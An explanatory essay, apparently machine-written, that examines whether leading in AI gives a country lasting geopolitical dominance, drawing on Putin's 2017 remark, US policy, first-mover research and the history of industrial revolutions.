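# Does leadership in AI bring lasting geopolitical dominance?

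## What the claim says, from Putin's remark to today

Many politicians, company heads and strategists hold that the country that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) will dominate the world, and some add that it will do so permanently. AI here means computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human intelligence, such as writing software, analysing satellite images or steering a drone. In practice the argument concerns the United States and China, which have the strongest AI companies. Officials cite the claim when they decide on chip exports, safety rules, military budgets and power plants, so it matters whether it is true. The claim is also vague, because "leads" and "dominates" can each mean several things and the people who repeat it seldom specify which they mean.

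### Putin's lesson in Yaroslavl

The best-known version comes from Vladimir Putin, Russia's president. On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, he gave a televised "open lesson" in Yaroslavl, a city northeast of Moscow. Organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). The live video reached 16,000 schools, according to CSUN's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* (2017), a university blog's extract from the magazine WIRED. Sherwin's *Putin lectures Russian schoolchildren* (2017) describes a half-hour lecture followed by questions, and notes that Russia had regional elections that month and a presidential election the next March.

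Putin's opening remarks, which the Kremlin published, were about competition and did not mention AI. He told the children that some countries had larger populations and better technology than Russia, and that Russia needed new kinds of advances to keep its sovereignty. Elsewhere in the event, he called AI the future of all humankind, with huge opportunities and threats that are hard to foresee, and said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world."

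Most retellings leave out the rest of Putin's remarks. He warned that a "monopolist position" for anyone would be strongly undesirable, as the Associated Press reported in *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017), and he promised that Russia would share its know-how. According to the news site GantNews, he said Russia would share AI as it already shared nuclear technology. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that the side whose drones lost would have no choice but to surrender. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, corrected "more excitable outlets" that had presented these remarks as a Russian plan to take over the world.

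The full remark is as much a warning as a boast. Putin was worried about a monopoly, so he evidently thought one was possible, but he also thought that others might prevent it or that a leader might give its lead away. Apart from the drones, he gave no reason why leadership in AI would bring rule over the world, and he didn't say how long that rule would last. Nocetti (2020), a Russia specialist at the French institute Ifri, calls the sentence hyperbole. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, credits it with moving AI from the laboratory to the forefront of international politics, which is probably its main importance. Russia did not become a leader in AI. The Moscow Times (2024) blames the invasion of Ukraine, which drove away technical talent, reduced investment and led to sanctions on the chips that AI needs.

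### Official versions since 2017

François Hollande, then president of France, made a similar claim before Putin did. In March 2017 he said that the nations that master AI "will be the powers of tomorrow", a line Nocetti quotes in Ifri's *Artificial Intelligence, The New Chess Piece Of Geopolitics*. Hollande's use of the plural allows for several nations to master AI and become powers, whereas Putin spoke of one ruler. This makes Hollande's claim much weaker and much easier to defend.

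Also in 2017, China's State Council published a "New Generation AI Development Plan", which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles noticed immediately, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer. But a country can aim to lead in AI without believing that the leader will dominate the others. China's top economic planning body has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The AI+ Initiative, the country's main blueprint for AI, is about using AI across industries and, according to Transformer, does not mention artificial general intelligence.

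Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Definitions vary in strictness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that can do most cognitive tasks at the level of the most competent humans. The definition used by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, covers every cognitive domain. In November 2024, the commission's top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The analogy to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, implies that AGI is a single thing a country either has or lacks, and that having it first immediately changes the balance of power.

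Donald Trump put the word "dominance" into policy. Three days after returning to office, he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which commits the government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The resulting plan, "Winning the Race", followed in July 2025. *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reproduces its text with experts' comments. In the preamble, which Carvao (2025) quotes, Trump wrote that breakthroughs in such technologies could "reshape the global balance of power". His officials wrote in the plan that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and that America must win this race as it won the space race. The space race is an awkward precedent because it had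 a clear goal, landing on the Moon, and reaching it gave the United States prestige but no control over the Soviet Union.

During 2026, US officials stated the claim in shorter and more absolute terms. In March the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the nation at the forefront of AI would become the pre-eminent military power, according to the National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*. In July Trump told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). On 13 September he said "whoever wins AI wins" in response to heads of leading AI companies who had asked for a slower pace of development, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. The next day he repeated the line in capitals. On 29 September he said that the race had only a winner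 and a loser and doubted that anyone could come second. He named no timetable or conditions, as MK.ru noted in *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026). The White House had earlier announced that the United States and China had agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents.

Later versions of the claim omit both Hollande's plural and Putin's worry about monopoly. Trump's slogan is close to a tautology, since he doesn't say what winning AI consists of or what the winner wins.

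Some people outside government have gone further and given a reason for the claim. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this view the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. It holds that AI will take over the work of improving AI, and that the leader will pull away from everyone else and gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough for complete world domination. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that a lead of only months could be decisive once AI is improving AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoped that a coalition of democracies, rather than a single country, could turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

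### Who gains from talk of a race

Many of the people who talk about an AI race also have a commercial interest in it. The publication Transformer has collected examples. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell Trump that America must win "the AI War"; Scale had received a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta warned senators in 2018 that restrictions in areas such as facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones. Opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing used the same argument in 2024. Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an AGI Manhattan Project and that his company needed billions in public money, but one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. After the July 2025 plan appeared, the White House collected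 companies' praise for it in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Aaron Levie, who runs the software firm Box, praised the plan's "mission to win the AI race" by removing roadblocks.

People with a stake in the claim can still be right about it. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Its own backer is also involved in the dispute, as a foundation that funded research centres behind the Biden administration's chip policy. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but argues that basing strategy on an incomplete picture of it could make things worse. The Hill reports that outside observers generally think the administration is not overstating the race or its importance, although the first one it cites is from Wedbush Securities, an investment firm.

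The companies making the claim also have conflicting interests. Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world, while Anthropic argues that America wins by keeping advanced chips away from China. Since the claim is used to support both policies, it cannot settle which is better. By September 2026, Altman and Amodei, who had both argued for beating China, were calling for a slower pace, and Trump was citing the race to argue against them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the claim is only a sales device. The financial interests do justify some caution about how often the claim is repeated, because the executives who endorse it have not all assessed it independently.

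### What a country can lead in

An AI model is a program that has learned its behaviour from data. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the program does its tasks well. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. Training such a model and running it for millions of users takes *compute* (computing power), which comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, while others publish them. A model with published weights is called an *open-weight model*, and anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it without the developer's permission.

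A country may count as the leader because it has the best models, controls the most compute, has the firms and citizens that use AI most widely, or has the armed forces that use it best. The size of the American lead depends heavily on which measure is used. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay by Colin Kahl in Foreign Affairs, puts American companies' share of the world's AI compute at roughly 70 percent and Chinese companies' share at around 10. The gap in spending is similarly wide. According to Brookings, four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in a single year, while Alibaba plans to spend just over $53 billion in three. But for everyday work such as summarising documents or writing routine code, Kahl finds the difference between the best American and the best Chinese models already marginal.

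The United States looks weaker on adoption. Trump's officials wrote in the July 2025 plan that the bottleneck was slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, and no longer necessarily the supply of models. Caleb Withers of CNAS added that Chinese open-weight models were then ahead of American ones in both capability and use.

Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, divide the contest into five races:

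- **Innovation**, meaning the race to AGI. American companies have a narrow lead, with China's top models only months behind.
- **National security**, where the task is to get AI into armed forces and intelligence agencies. Slow procurement holds the Pentagon back, while the Chinese state can direct commercial technology into military use.
- **The economy.** American firms excel in software. China leads the world in installing industrial robots.
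- **The global "tech stack"**, the chips, data centres and technical standards on which other countries build. American investment favours wealthy partners, and China offers cheaper, "good enough" systems in Africa, Asia and Latin America.
- **The race to the bottom**, in which both sides cut corners on safety. Here the aim is to stay out.

Kahl and Mitre want the United States to do well in all of these, so their scheme works better as a list of tasks for a government than as a theory of which race decides the others. However, they suggest that the advantage of being first may not prove decisive as frontier models become easier to obtain. McDonald and Burrows argue more bluntly in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that the ability to deploy AI at scale matters far more than having the most powerful model. In his later essay, Kahl expects America to lead in some domains and China in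 others.

Believers in the dominance doctrine reply that a sufficiently capable AI would design the robots, run the procurement and write the software, so whoever won the race to AGI would soon win the rest. The two camps differ mainly on whether a lead in models carries over into everything else, which explains why officials can disagree about what victory would look like. For the commission, winning meant reaching AGI first, while for David Sacks, as Trump's adviser on AI, it meant that 80 percent of the world used American technology.

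### Advantage, primacy and dominance

A state can also be ahead to different degrees. It has an *advantage* when it has more or better of something than a rival, *primacy* when it is the strongest single state, and *dominance* when it can get its way against the combined resistance of the others. If national strength could be added up, and the leader had 40 percent of the world's total, its main rival 25 percent and all other states together 35 percent, the leader would have primacy. It would have dominance only if the other states could not or would not combine against it.

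Official documents switch between these. Trump's order uses "leadership" in its title and "dominance" in its policy clause, and the July 2025 plan pairs the goal of global dominance with the hope that allies will build on American technology. Vivek Chilukuri, another CNAS commentator, sees a tension there, since foreign governments already worry that Washington will exploit their dependence. A supplier that has to keep its customers willing to buy has influence over them but does not yet dominate them.

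The official statements include no figure for how long the lead in AI, or the dominance it is supposed to bring, would last. According to Graylin, Washington believes in a "permanent" advantage. The writer Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, doubts that the race has a clear end point. If it has none, a country has to keep re-earning its leadership. About 25 years, or a generation, seems a fair minimum for calling dominance "durable", because a determined rival could wait out anything much shorter. How long the lead in AI must last to produce that dominance is a separate question. On Aschenbrenner's account, months might be enough. If factories, hospitals and armies must first reorganise themselves around the technology, the leader probably needs to stay ahead for a decade or more, through many generations of models.

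### The five premises

Spelled out, the claim is a chain:

1. **The lead is real and lasts.** One country is ahead in AI in some respect that matters, and rivals do not close the gap before it has paid off.
2. **It becomes economic strength.** The leader's economy grows faster than those of countries with slightly weaker AI, or with the same AI slightly later.
3. **It becomes military strength.** The leader's forces gain an edge that others cannot offset with older weapons, greater numbers or nuclear deterrence.
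4. **Strength becomes control over others.** Foreign governments give way on matters that they would otherwise decide for themselves, out of fear or because they depend on the leader's technology.
5. **Rivals cannot or do not stop it**, whether by imitation, alliance, sabotage or war.

The five premises are less likely to hold together than any one of them is alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it. The probability that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. This estimate is somewhat low, because a country might gain control through wealth alone or through arms alone. If either is enough and the two are independent, the probability of getting at least one is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and the probability for the whole argument rises to 0.8 × 0.96 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 49 percent. But the premises are not independent. An *intelligence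 explosion*, the rapid and self-reinforcing progress that would follow if AI systems did the work of improving AI, would make nearly all of them more likely at once. People who expect one tend to find the whole argument plausible, while people who don't can accept two or three of the premises and still find the conclusion far-fetched.

The chain of reasoning can also fail at a late step. A country could lead in AI, grow richer for it and field the best army in the world, but still be unable to dictate to other countries. A government might sensibly compete for the wealth and military strength alone.

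## First-mover advantage and the advantages of following

Anyone who urges a country to win the AI race assumes that developing the technology first is worth more than developing it second. If two countries both end up with a technology, both get most of its benefits, such as cheaper goods or better medicine, and the leader keeps only the extra it gained by being early. Business economists call this extra gain *first-mover advantage*, and they have spent some forty years trying to establish whether firms have it.

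### Why firms go first, and why they wait

Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, popularised the term and asked for proof that the advantage existed. They measured it by economic profit, which is what a firm earns beyond the cost of its capital. By this measure, a pioneer with a large market share that loses money has no first-mover advantage.

They saw three ways for a pioneer to gain. The first is technological leadership. A firm that starts early gains experience sooner, which lowers its costs, and it may win the race for a patent. A pioneer can also capture scarce assets, such as raw materials or good locations, before anyone else wants them. Finally, it can benefit from switching costs, because customers who have paid for a product and learned to use it need a good reason to leave.

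Followers have advantages too, and Lieberman and Montgomery listed four. A follower can free-ride on the pioneer's research and on the pioneer's work in creating a market. It can wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. A change in technology may give it a new way into the market. And inertia may slow the pioneer's response, because the pioneer has invested in the old way of doing things and is used to it.

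In the encyclopedia entry *First Mover Advantage*, Lieberman (2010) added network effects to the list of pioneers' advantages. Network effects arise when people prefer a product because many others use it. He was sceptical about two of the older mechanisms. He argued that a technological lead is hard to keep where progress is rapid, since rivals get more chances to leapfrog the pioneer, and that capturing scarce assets seldom brings a large advantage in practice.

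Following can also be expensive. Scherer (2015) points out that a company imitating a new airliner may have to spend as much money and time as the first mover did. Scherer also cites a 1987 survey by Levin and colleagues, which found that in 86 percent of the industries covered, duplicating a major unpatented product cost more than half of what the first mover had spent on research and development.

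### The missing failures

Until the early 1990s, the data seemed clearly to favour pioneers. In studies of one large business database, pioneers had an average market share of about 30 percent, compared with 19 percent for early followers and 13 percent for late entrants, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail*. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) found serious faults in such figures. The database covered only surviving businesses, so the average excluded pioneers that had gone bankrupt. Firms also classified themselves, and 52 percent said they were pioneers, sometimes several in the same market.

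Golder and Tellis instead searched hundreds of articles and books written at the time to find out which firm had first sold each kind of product, then checked what had become of that firm by 1990. They examined 50 product categories, but their failure rates and market shares rest on 36, because the other 14 were too old for them to identify the pioneer. The first 17 of the 36 were consumer products such as video recorders and light beer. The results surprised them, so they added 19 categories that should have made pioneers look better, 12 from a trade magazine's list of long-lived leading brands and 7 with famous pioneers, such as copiers and instant photography.

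Of the 36 pioneers, 17 (47 percent) had failed, meaning that the brand had disappeared from that market. The failure rate was 67 percent for durable goods, where technology changes more, and 28 percent for non-durable goods such as detergent. Pioneers had an average market share of 10 percent, and only four of them still led. In categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer had led for five years. MITS, for example, sold the first personal computer in 1975, but by the time of the study the market leader was IBM, which had entered in 1981.

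Leaving out failed pioneers nearly doubles the apparent reward for going first. Surviving pioneers made up 53 percent of the total and had an average share of 19 percent, so the average across all pioneers, counting failures as zero, was about 10 percent (0.53 × 19). Golder and Tellis think the rest of the difference, between 19 and 30 percent, probably arose because earlier researchers had counted successful latecomers as pioneers.

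Golder and Tellis also tracked "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. These firms entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers but did far better. Only 8 percent failed, and 53 percent still led their markets. Golder and Tellis attribute this to the firms' willingness to commit large resources. So although the study is evidence against the value of being first, it is much weaker evidence against the value of being ahead once a technology takes off. American AI companies spend enormous sums, so they may have more in common with the early leaders than with the pioneers.

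Market share is also a poor measure of profit, and some of the failed pioneers may have made good money before they left. But UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 2003 study in which Boulding and Christen found that being first lowered long-run profits on average. It also describes a 2016 study of European mobile telephony, in which the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantage in both market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Lieberman himself concludes that being first is better "in some circumstances".

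### From firms to states, and from products to AI

States differ from firms in ways that matter here. They rarely cease to exist, so the 47 percent failure rate has no direct equivalent. A country that loses its lead in AI will still have an AI industry and an army. States can classify research, ban exports and subsidise a losing competitor for decades. They can also attack a rival, which could turn a brief lead into a lasting one. A firm can be content with a profitable second place, but dominance is a matter of relative power.

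Most talk of an AI race relies on the mechanism of technological leadership. A state has to protect its lead mainly through secrecy, since a rival government can ignore its patents. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that knowledge about AI leaks too quickly for secrecy to protect a lead. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about its methods. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

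Arbel and Tokson think the release of o1 itself greatly helped competitors by proving that the approach worked. This is the follower's advantage of resolved uncertainty, and keeping methods secret does not remove it, because the leader must still reveal its product to sell it. They add that o1 shifted the contest from computing power, where America was strongest, towards algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate. This shift resembles the technological changes that let followers into other markets.

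Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, a method of printing very fine circuits on chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and manufacturing skills that a rival can't download or learn from a paper. A lead in AI is therefore likely to last longer if it rests on hardware than if it rests on ideas.

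The scarce assets in AI include advanced chips, electricity and skilled researchers. States may do better at capturing these assets than the firms Lieberman describes, because states can use export controls to keep them from a rival. But a government also has reasons to share. A firm that controlled a vital input would be unlikely to sell it to its main competitor, yet in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, then its second most powerful chip, to approved customers in China. Kahl attributes the decision to a belief that such sales would earn revenue and strengthen American standards without endangering the American lead.

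Switching costs look low so far, at least for ordinary users. Arbel and Tokson cite industry commentators who say people treat models as interchangeable and switch between them based on price and convenience. They also see few network effects, though they acknowledge strong arguments on both sides about whether lasting advantages could still emerge. An army or foreign ministry that has built its procedures around one supplier's system would presumably find it harder to switch.

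Even strong network effects might not protect the first mover. *First In, First Out* (Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy, 2004) studied 45 office products and consumer durables and found that network effects generally shortened the pioneer's survival. It qualified this finding for radical and technologically intense products, and AI is probably both, so the result doesn't settle whether network effects would protect a pioneer in AI.

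Inertia affects states too. Ministries and armies are at least as hard to reorganise as companies, and Trump's officials have complained that large American organisations are slow to adopt AI. A follower with fewer old systems to replace could gain more from a slightly weaker model than the leader gains from a better one. On balance, the business research gives little reason to expect a lasting advantage from being first with a model, and somewhat more reason to expect one from large, sustained investment in things that are hard to copy.

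### Whether the race has a finish line

People who describe AI competition as a race assume that it will end at some point, in which case the size of the winner's lead would not matter. Economists who study first-mover advantage do not make this assumption. If the competition has no end, a lead is worth only what the leader gains while it lasts.

Kahl thinks the US government is mistaken to treat AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". He thinks the two countries are more likely to lead in different domains, a result he calls an "asymmetric" bipolarity.

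Arbel and Tokson argue that military AI will keep improving with no fixed endpoint and that rivals will keep copying it, so a leader could make its advantage permanent only by using it to disable the rival. It would have to conquer the other country, destroy its capacity for AI research and monitor it from then on, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to force it to submit. They write that officials who have this in mind when they talk of winning should tell the public. Their argument shows that a lead would bring lasting dominance only if the leader were willing to use it, not that dominance is impossible.

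Dan Wang doubts that an American lead in AI would last long enough to secure dominance. He wrote in his 2025 letter that China is behind but "not by years", so if American laboratories built a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), Chinese ones could probably follow soon after. Unless the advantage were decisive immediately, America might lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the letter and replies that being first mattered a great deal in the Second World War, which would have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. He is less sure that coming second made much difference in the Cold War. The precedent suggests that a short monopoly is most useful to a country already fighting for its survival.

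People who believe the AI race has a finish line reply that superintelligence could be one. Aschenbrenner, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, expects it to give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He believes a lead of months is enough. If he is right, evidence that rivals copy quickly does not refute him, because even a copy made four months later may come too late. The outcome depends on whether the leader can turn superintelligence into usable power faster than others can reproduce it.

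Even if there is such a threshold, the leader might not notice crossing it. In 1949, American aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet nuclear test, so Washington knew that its monopoly was over. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, neither side is likely to have an equivalent signal for superintelligence, and people may accept only gradually that it exists. The leader could then miss its chance to act, but its rival could also fail to see the danger.

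This dispute matters for safety rules. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that sacrificing safety permanently for an advantage that disappears within months makes no sense. That follows if the contest is open-ended, but if it has a finish line, a few months could matter a great deal. Even then, a country that reached the finish line with an AI it could not control would have gained little.

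### When being first matters

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs essay, offer a way to sort out these disagreements. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman has built AI systems for the US government. They ask three questions:

1. Will AI reach superintelligence, or will it remain "bounded and jagged", meaning impressive but uneven, and subject to limits for an extended period?
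2. Are breakthroughs easy or hard to copy?
3. Is China racing for the frontier, or is it concentrating on using AI widely and imitating American advances?

Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds. The table shows what being first would bring in each.

| AI progress and copying | If China races | If China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | Possibly an enduring technological, economic and military advantage | The United States stands alone, though not necessarily for good |
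| Superintelligence, easy to copy | A short lead, but a dangerous one to concede | A brief American monopoly |
| Bounded AI, hard to copy | A valuable lead in a long contest of innovation | A comfortable American lead, with time to entrench it |
| Bounded AI, easy to copy | Little, unless the leader also commercialises and spreads its AI faster | Little; the contest is about deployment, as it was with 5G mobile networks |

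Being first matters most if AI reaches superintelligence and is hard to copy, which is the only case where the lead itself comes close to producing dominance. If AI is bounded but hard to copy, the leader gains a real advantage, but one similar to a country's lead in aircraft or medicine. If AI is bounded and easy to copy, a government that spends heavily on being first mostly pays for research that others will use.

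The combination of superintelligence and easy copying is the hardest to judge. The lead would be short, but Sullivan and Feldman note that Washington could try to use even a narrow window to block others from reaching the frontier. That could lead to lasting dominance, by the route that Arbel and Tokson describe, or to war. Sullivan and Feldman mention that Washington could instead use the time to strengthen American and allied defences, which would make the country safer without giving it control over others.

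Whether China races now seems to matter less than the other two questions, partly because it could change its strategy. Sullivan and Feldman expect that it would start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence. China's present strategy affects how soon it could challenge an American lead, but choosing not to race today does not guarantee that it will hold back over the next decade.

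The three answers also influence one another. Export controls can make copying harder, and whether Beijing races depends partly on how far it expects AI to advance and how hard it expects catching up to be. If superintelligence speeds up the leader's research, the lead may become self-reinforcing, which Sullivan and Feldman treat as the extreme case of "hard to catch up". But very capable AI could also help a follower work out what the leader had done.

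For these reasons the eight worlds are not equally likely, so we can't find the odds by counting them. Someone who gave superintelligence a 50 percent chance, and thought copying would then have a 30 percent chance of being hard, would put 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percent, on the worlds where being first matters most. Someone who expected AI to improve itself rapidly and the leader to keep the results secret could reasonably put the figure several times higher.

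## What earlier general-purpose technologies did to the balance of power

Steam power, machine tools, electricity and computers are better guides than the record of firms to what a technological lead does for a country. Each was a *general-purpose technology*, one that improves over time and comes to be used across most of the economy, and strategists often put AI in the same class. Two of the three industrial revolutions since 1780 ended with a new country as the world's leading economy. Scholars agree that technology had a lot to do with this but disagree about how, and how much a country gains from having the best AI models depends on which explanation is right.

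### Two theories of how countries rise

The older answer is *leading-sector theory*, in which a breakthrough creates a new industry, such as cotton spinning or synthetic dyes, that grows much faster than the rest of the economy. Most of the important inventions come from one country, and for a while its firms have little competition, so they can export worldwide at high prices. The profits make that country grow faster than its rivals until they learn to make the same goods. The historian Paul Kennedy helped to popularise the theory, according to a book review in the IMF's magazine (2024). In the strict version by the political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson, a single economy dominates the new industry while it is growing fastest and takes most of the immediate profits.

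Ding proposed a different mechanism in his 2021 Oxford thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, and developed it in a 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a general-purpose technology does little for an economy until other industries invent machines and methods that use it and factories reorganise around it. That work depends more on having many ordinary engineers and mechanics than on a few brilliant inventors. Countries that train many such people adopt the technology faster in one industry after another, so their productivity grows faster for decades, and eventually one of them overtakes the old leader. Ding calls the schools and training systems that produce these people "skill infrastructure".

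The theories make different predictions, which Ding checks against the historical record:

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later |
| What the leader does better | Invents first and earns monopoly profits from exports | Adopts more widely at home |
| Where productivity grows | In a few new industries | Across many industries |
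| Which institutions matter | Elite research, and secrecy to stop inventions leaking | Broad technical education |

Under leading-sector theory, a country gains an advantage from AI by building the best models and keeping rivals from copying them. Under Ding's theory, copying matters less because a rival that obtains a model still has to put it to use in its hospitals, factories and offices.

### Britain and mechanisation

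Cotton looks like a perfect leading sector. British inventors transformed spinning in the 1760s, and output rose by 2,200 percent between 1770 and 1815. Cotton made up 1 percent of Britain's major exports in 1750 and almost 40 percent in 1801.

Ding argues that cotton's growth came too early, and its share of the economy was too small, to explain Britain's rise. British industry as a whole sped up only after 1815, when its trend growth rate rose from 2 percent a year to a peak of 3.8 percent by 1825, but the growth of cotton output had been slowing since the 1780s. Cotton was only 1 percent of industrial production in 1770 and 8 percent in 1815. Between 1800 and 1860 it contributed 43 percent of the increase in exports but 8 percent of the increase in national income.

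The steam engine, the most famous invention of the period, eventually transformed the British economy, but Ding thinks most of its effect came after Britain was already ahead. In 1800, 25 years after James Watt's engine went on sale, Manchester had only about 32 engines, although it was a booming industrial centre. High-pressure engines did not become economical in textile mills until the early 1840s. Britain also earned little from exporting steam engines. Watt's firm sold 110 abroad in 50 years, and by 1825 French and American manufacturers were making them at lower prices.

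Mechanisation, the spread of iron machinery through one trade after another, is the technology that fits his timetable. Precision tools such as the all-iron lathe appeared in the late eighteenth century but remained crude until about 1815. Engineers improved and standardised them over the next two decades. Mechanical engineering accounted for 18 percent of British patents in the 1780s and 34 percent in the 1830s.

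Ding argues that Britain made better use of inventions than France because it had more people who could build, adapt and repair machines, and institutions that trained them, such as the mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures. France was the world's scientific centre until the 1830s, and continental inventors produced the Jacquard loom, chlorine bleaching and a machine for making paper continuously. But a proverb of the time held that a thing had to be invented in France and worked out in England to be perfect, and two French travellers who visited Britain in 1786 called ironworking one of the most essential trades and the one "in which we are most deficient".

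Some evidence counts against his argument. In one list of inventions, Britain accounts for 44 percent of the world's major innovations between 1811 and 1849, twice the American share, so Britain led in invention as well as adoption. Economic historians also disagree about how broad the growth was. Deirdre McCloskey estimated that industries outside agriculture and the famous modernised sectors contributed 46 percent of productivity growth between 1780 and 1860, while Nicholas Crafts put their share at 10 percent. Much of this gap arose because Crafts lowered the estimate for the whole economy but kept McCloskey's figures for the modernised sectors, which left less growth to attribute to other industries. He later conceded that those industries might have advanced more than he had allowed. Trade figures also suggest that growth was broad. If Britain's other manufacturers had stagnated, the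 country should have begun to import such goods, but its exports of them kept pace with cotton exports throughout the first half of the nineteenth century.

### Britain's ban on exporting machines

British governments acted as though leading-sector theory were true long before anyone formulated it. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) lists the statutes that Parliament passed from 1695 onward to keep textile machinery and the people who understood it in the country. Acts of 1785 and 1786 covered the metal trades and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. In 1799 Parliament added a measure against recruiting coal miners to work abroad. Jeremy concludes that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge.

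By the 1820s, members of Parliament were saying the same. In May 1824 a select committee reported that many skilled workers had left despite the law and that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop them, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The committee also heard that some British artisans stayed abroad because they wrongly believed they had broken the law by leaving and would be punished if they returned. It recommended repealing the restrictions on artisans completely, and Parliament did so that year.

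The ban on exporting machines lasted longer. In a February 1825 debate recorded in Hansard, Joseph Hume, the MP who led the campaign against the ban, told the Commons that customs officers could hardly tell banned machines from permitted ones and that much banned machinery had left the country in the previous year. He said France charged a 35 percent duty on English machines that were legal to export, but let a machine in without difficulty if the importer swore that it was smuggled. William Huskisson, the minister responsible for trade, admitted in the same debate that he had been allowing exports of hydraulic presses and some other machines on his own authority. He said that laws that could not be enforced should not be kept, but he was unsure whether to abolish or amend them.

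Manufacturers who used the machines wanted to keep Britain's ban on exporting them. Hansard records that in June 1825 the people of Nottingham petitioned Parliament to retain it because of the "immense advantages" that British manufacturers drew from "exclusive possession" of the machinery. Machine-makers stood to gain from lifting the ban. One speaker in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery* said that British firms had to turn away orders worth £20,000 while their workmen went hungry, and that skilled men were emigrating every day to build the same machines for foreign customers. Parliament lifted the ban in 1843. Nvidia and Anthropic are now in a similar dispute over selling chips to China.

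The bans may have slowed the followers, but they did not stop them from catching up. By 1833 France had an estimated 946 steam engines, 759 of them made by French firms, according to Ding. But the episode is weaker evidence against export controls in general. Hume said that apprentices made many of the banned machines, so a foreign workshop with a few British emigrants could presumably make them too. Controls on something much harder to build might work better. Despite the leaks, Britain remained the leading industrial economy for decades. Ding's theory can explain this, because France could import a machine much more easily than train a generation of mechanics.

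### How the United States overtook Britain

The United States overtook Britain between about 1870 and 1914. According to leading-sector accounts, this was due in particular to steel, electricity, chemicals and motor vehicles. If these accounts are right, American firms should have made most of the breakthroughs in those industries.

Ding checked this against a list of major innovations that other scholars had used to show American superiority. American firms introduced 45 percent of all the listed innovations between 1850 and 1914, but only six of the 29 in the four industries, or 21 percent. German firms introduced nine, British firms six and French firms five, and the other three are attributed to several countries. The American share was 27 percent in electricity, 25 percent in chemicals, 17 percent in motor vehicles and zero in steel. These numbers are small, and the count gives minor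 improvements the same weight as revolutionary ones, but the error would have to be large for the true American share to be close to a monopoly.

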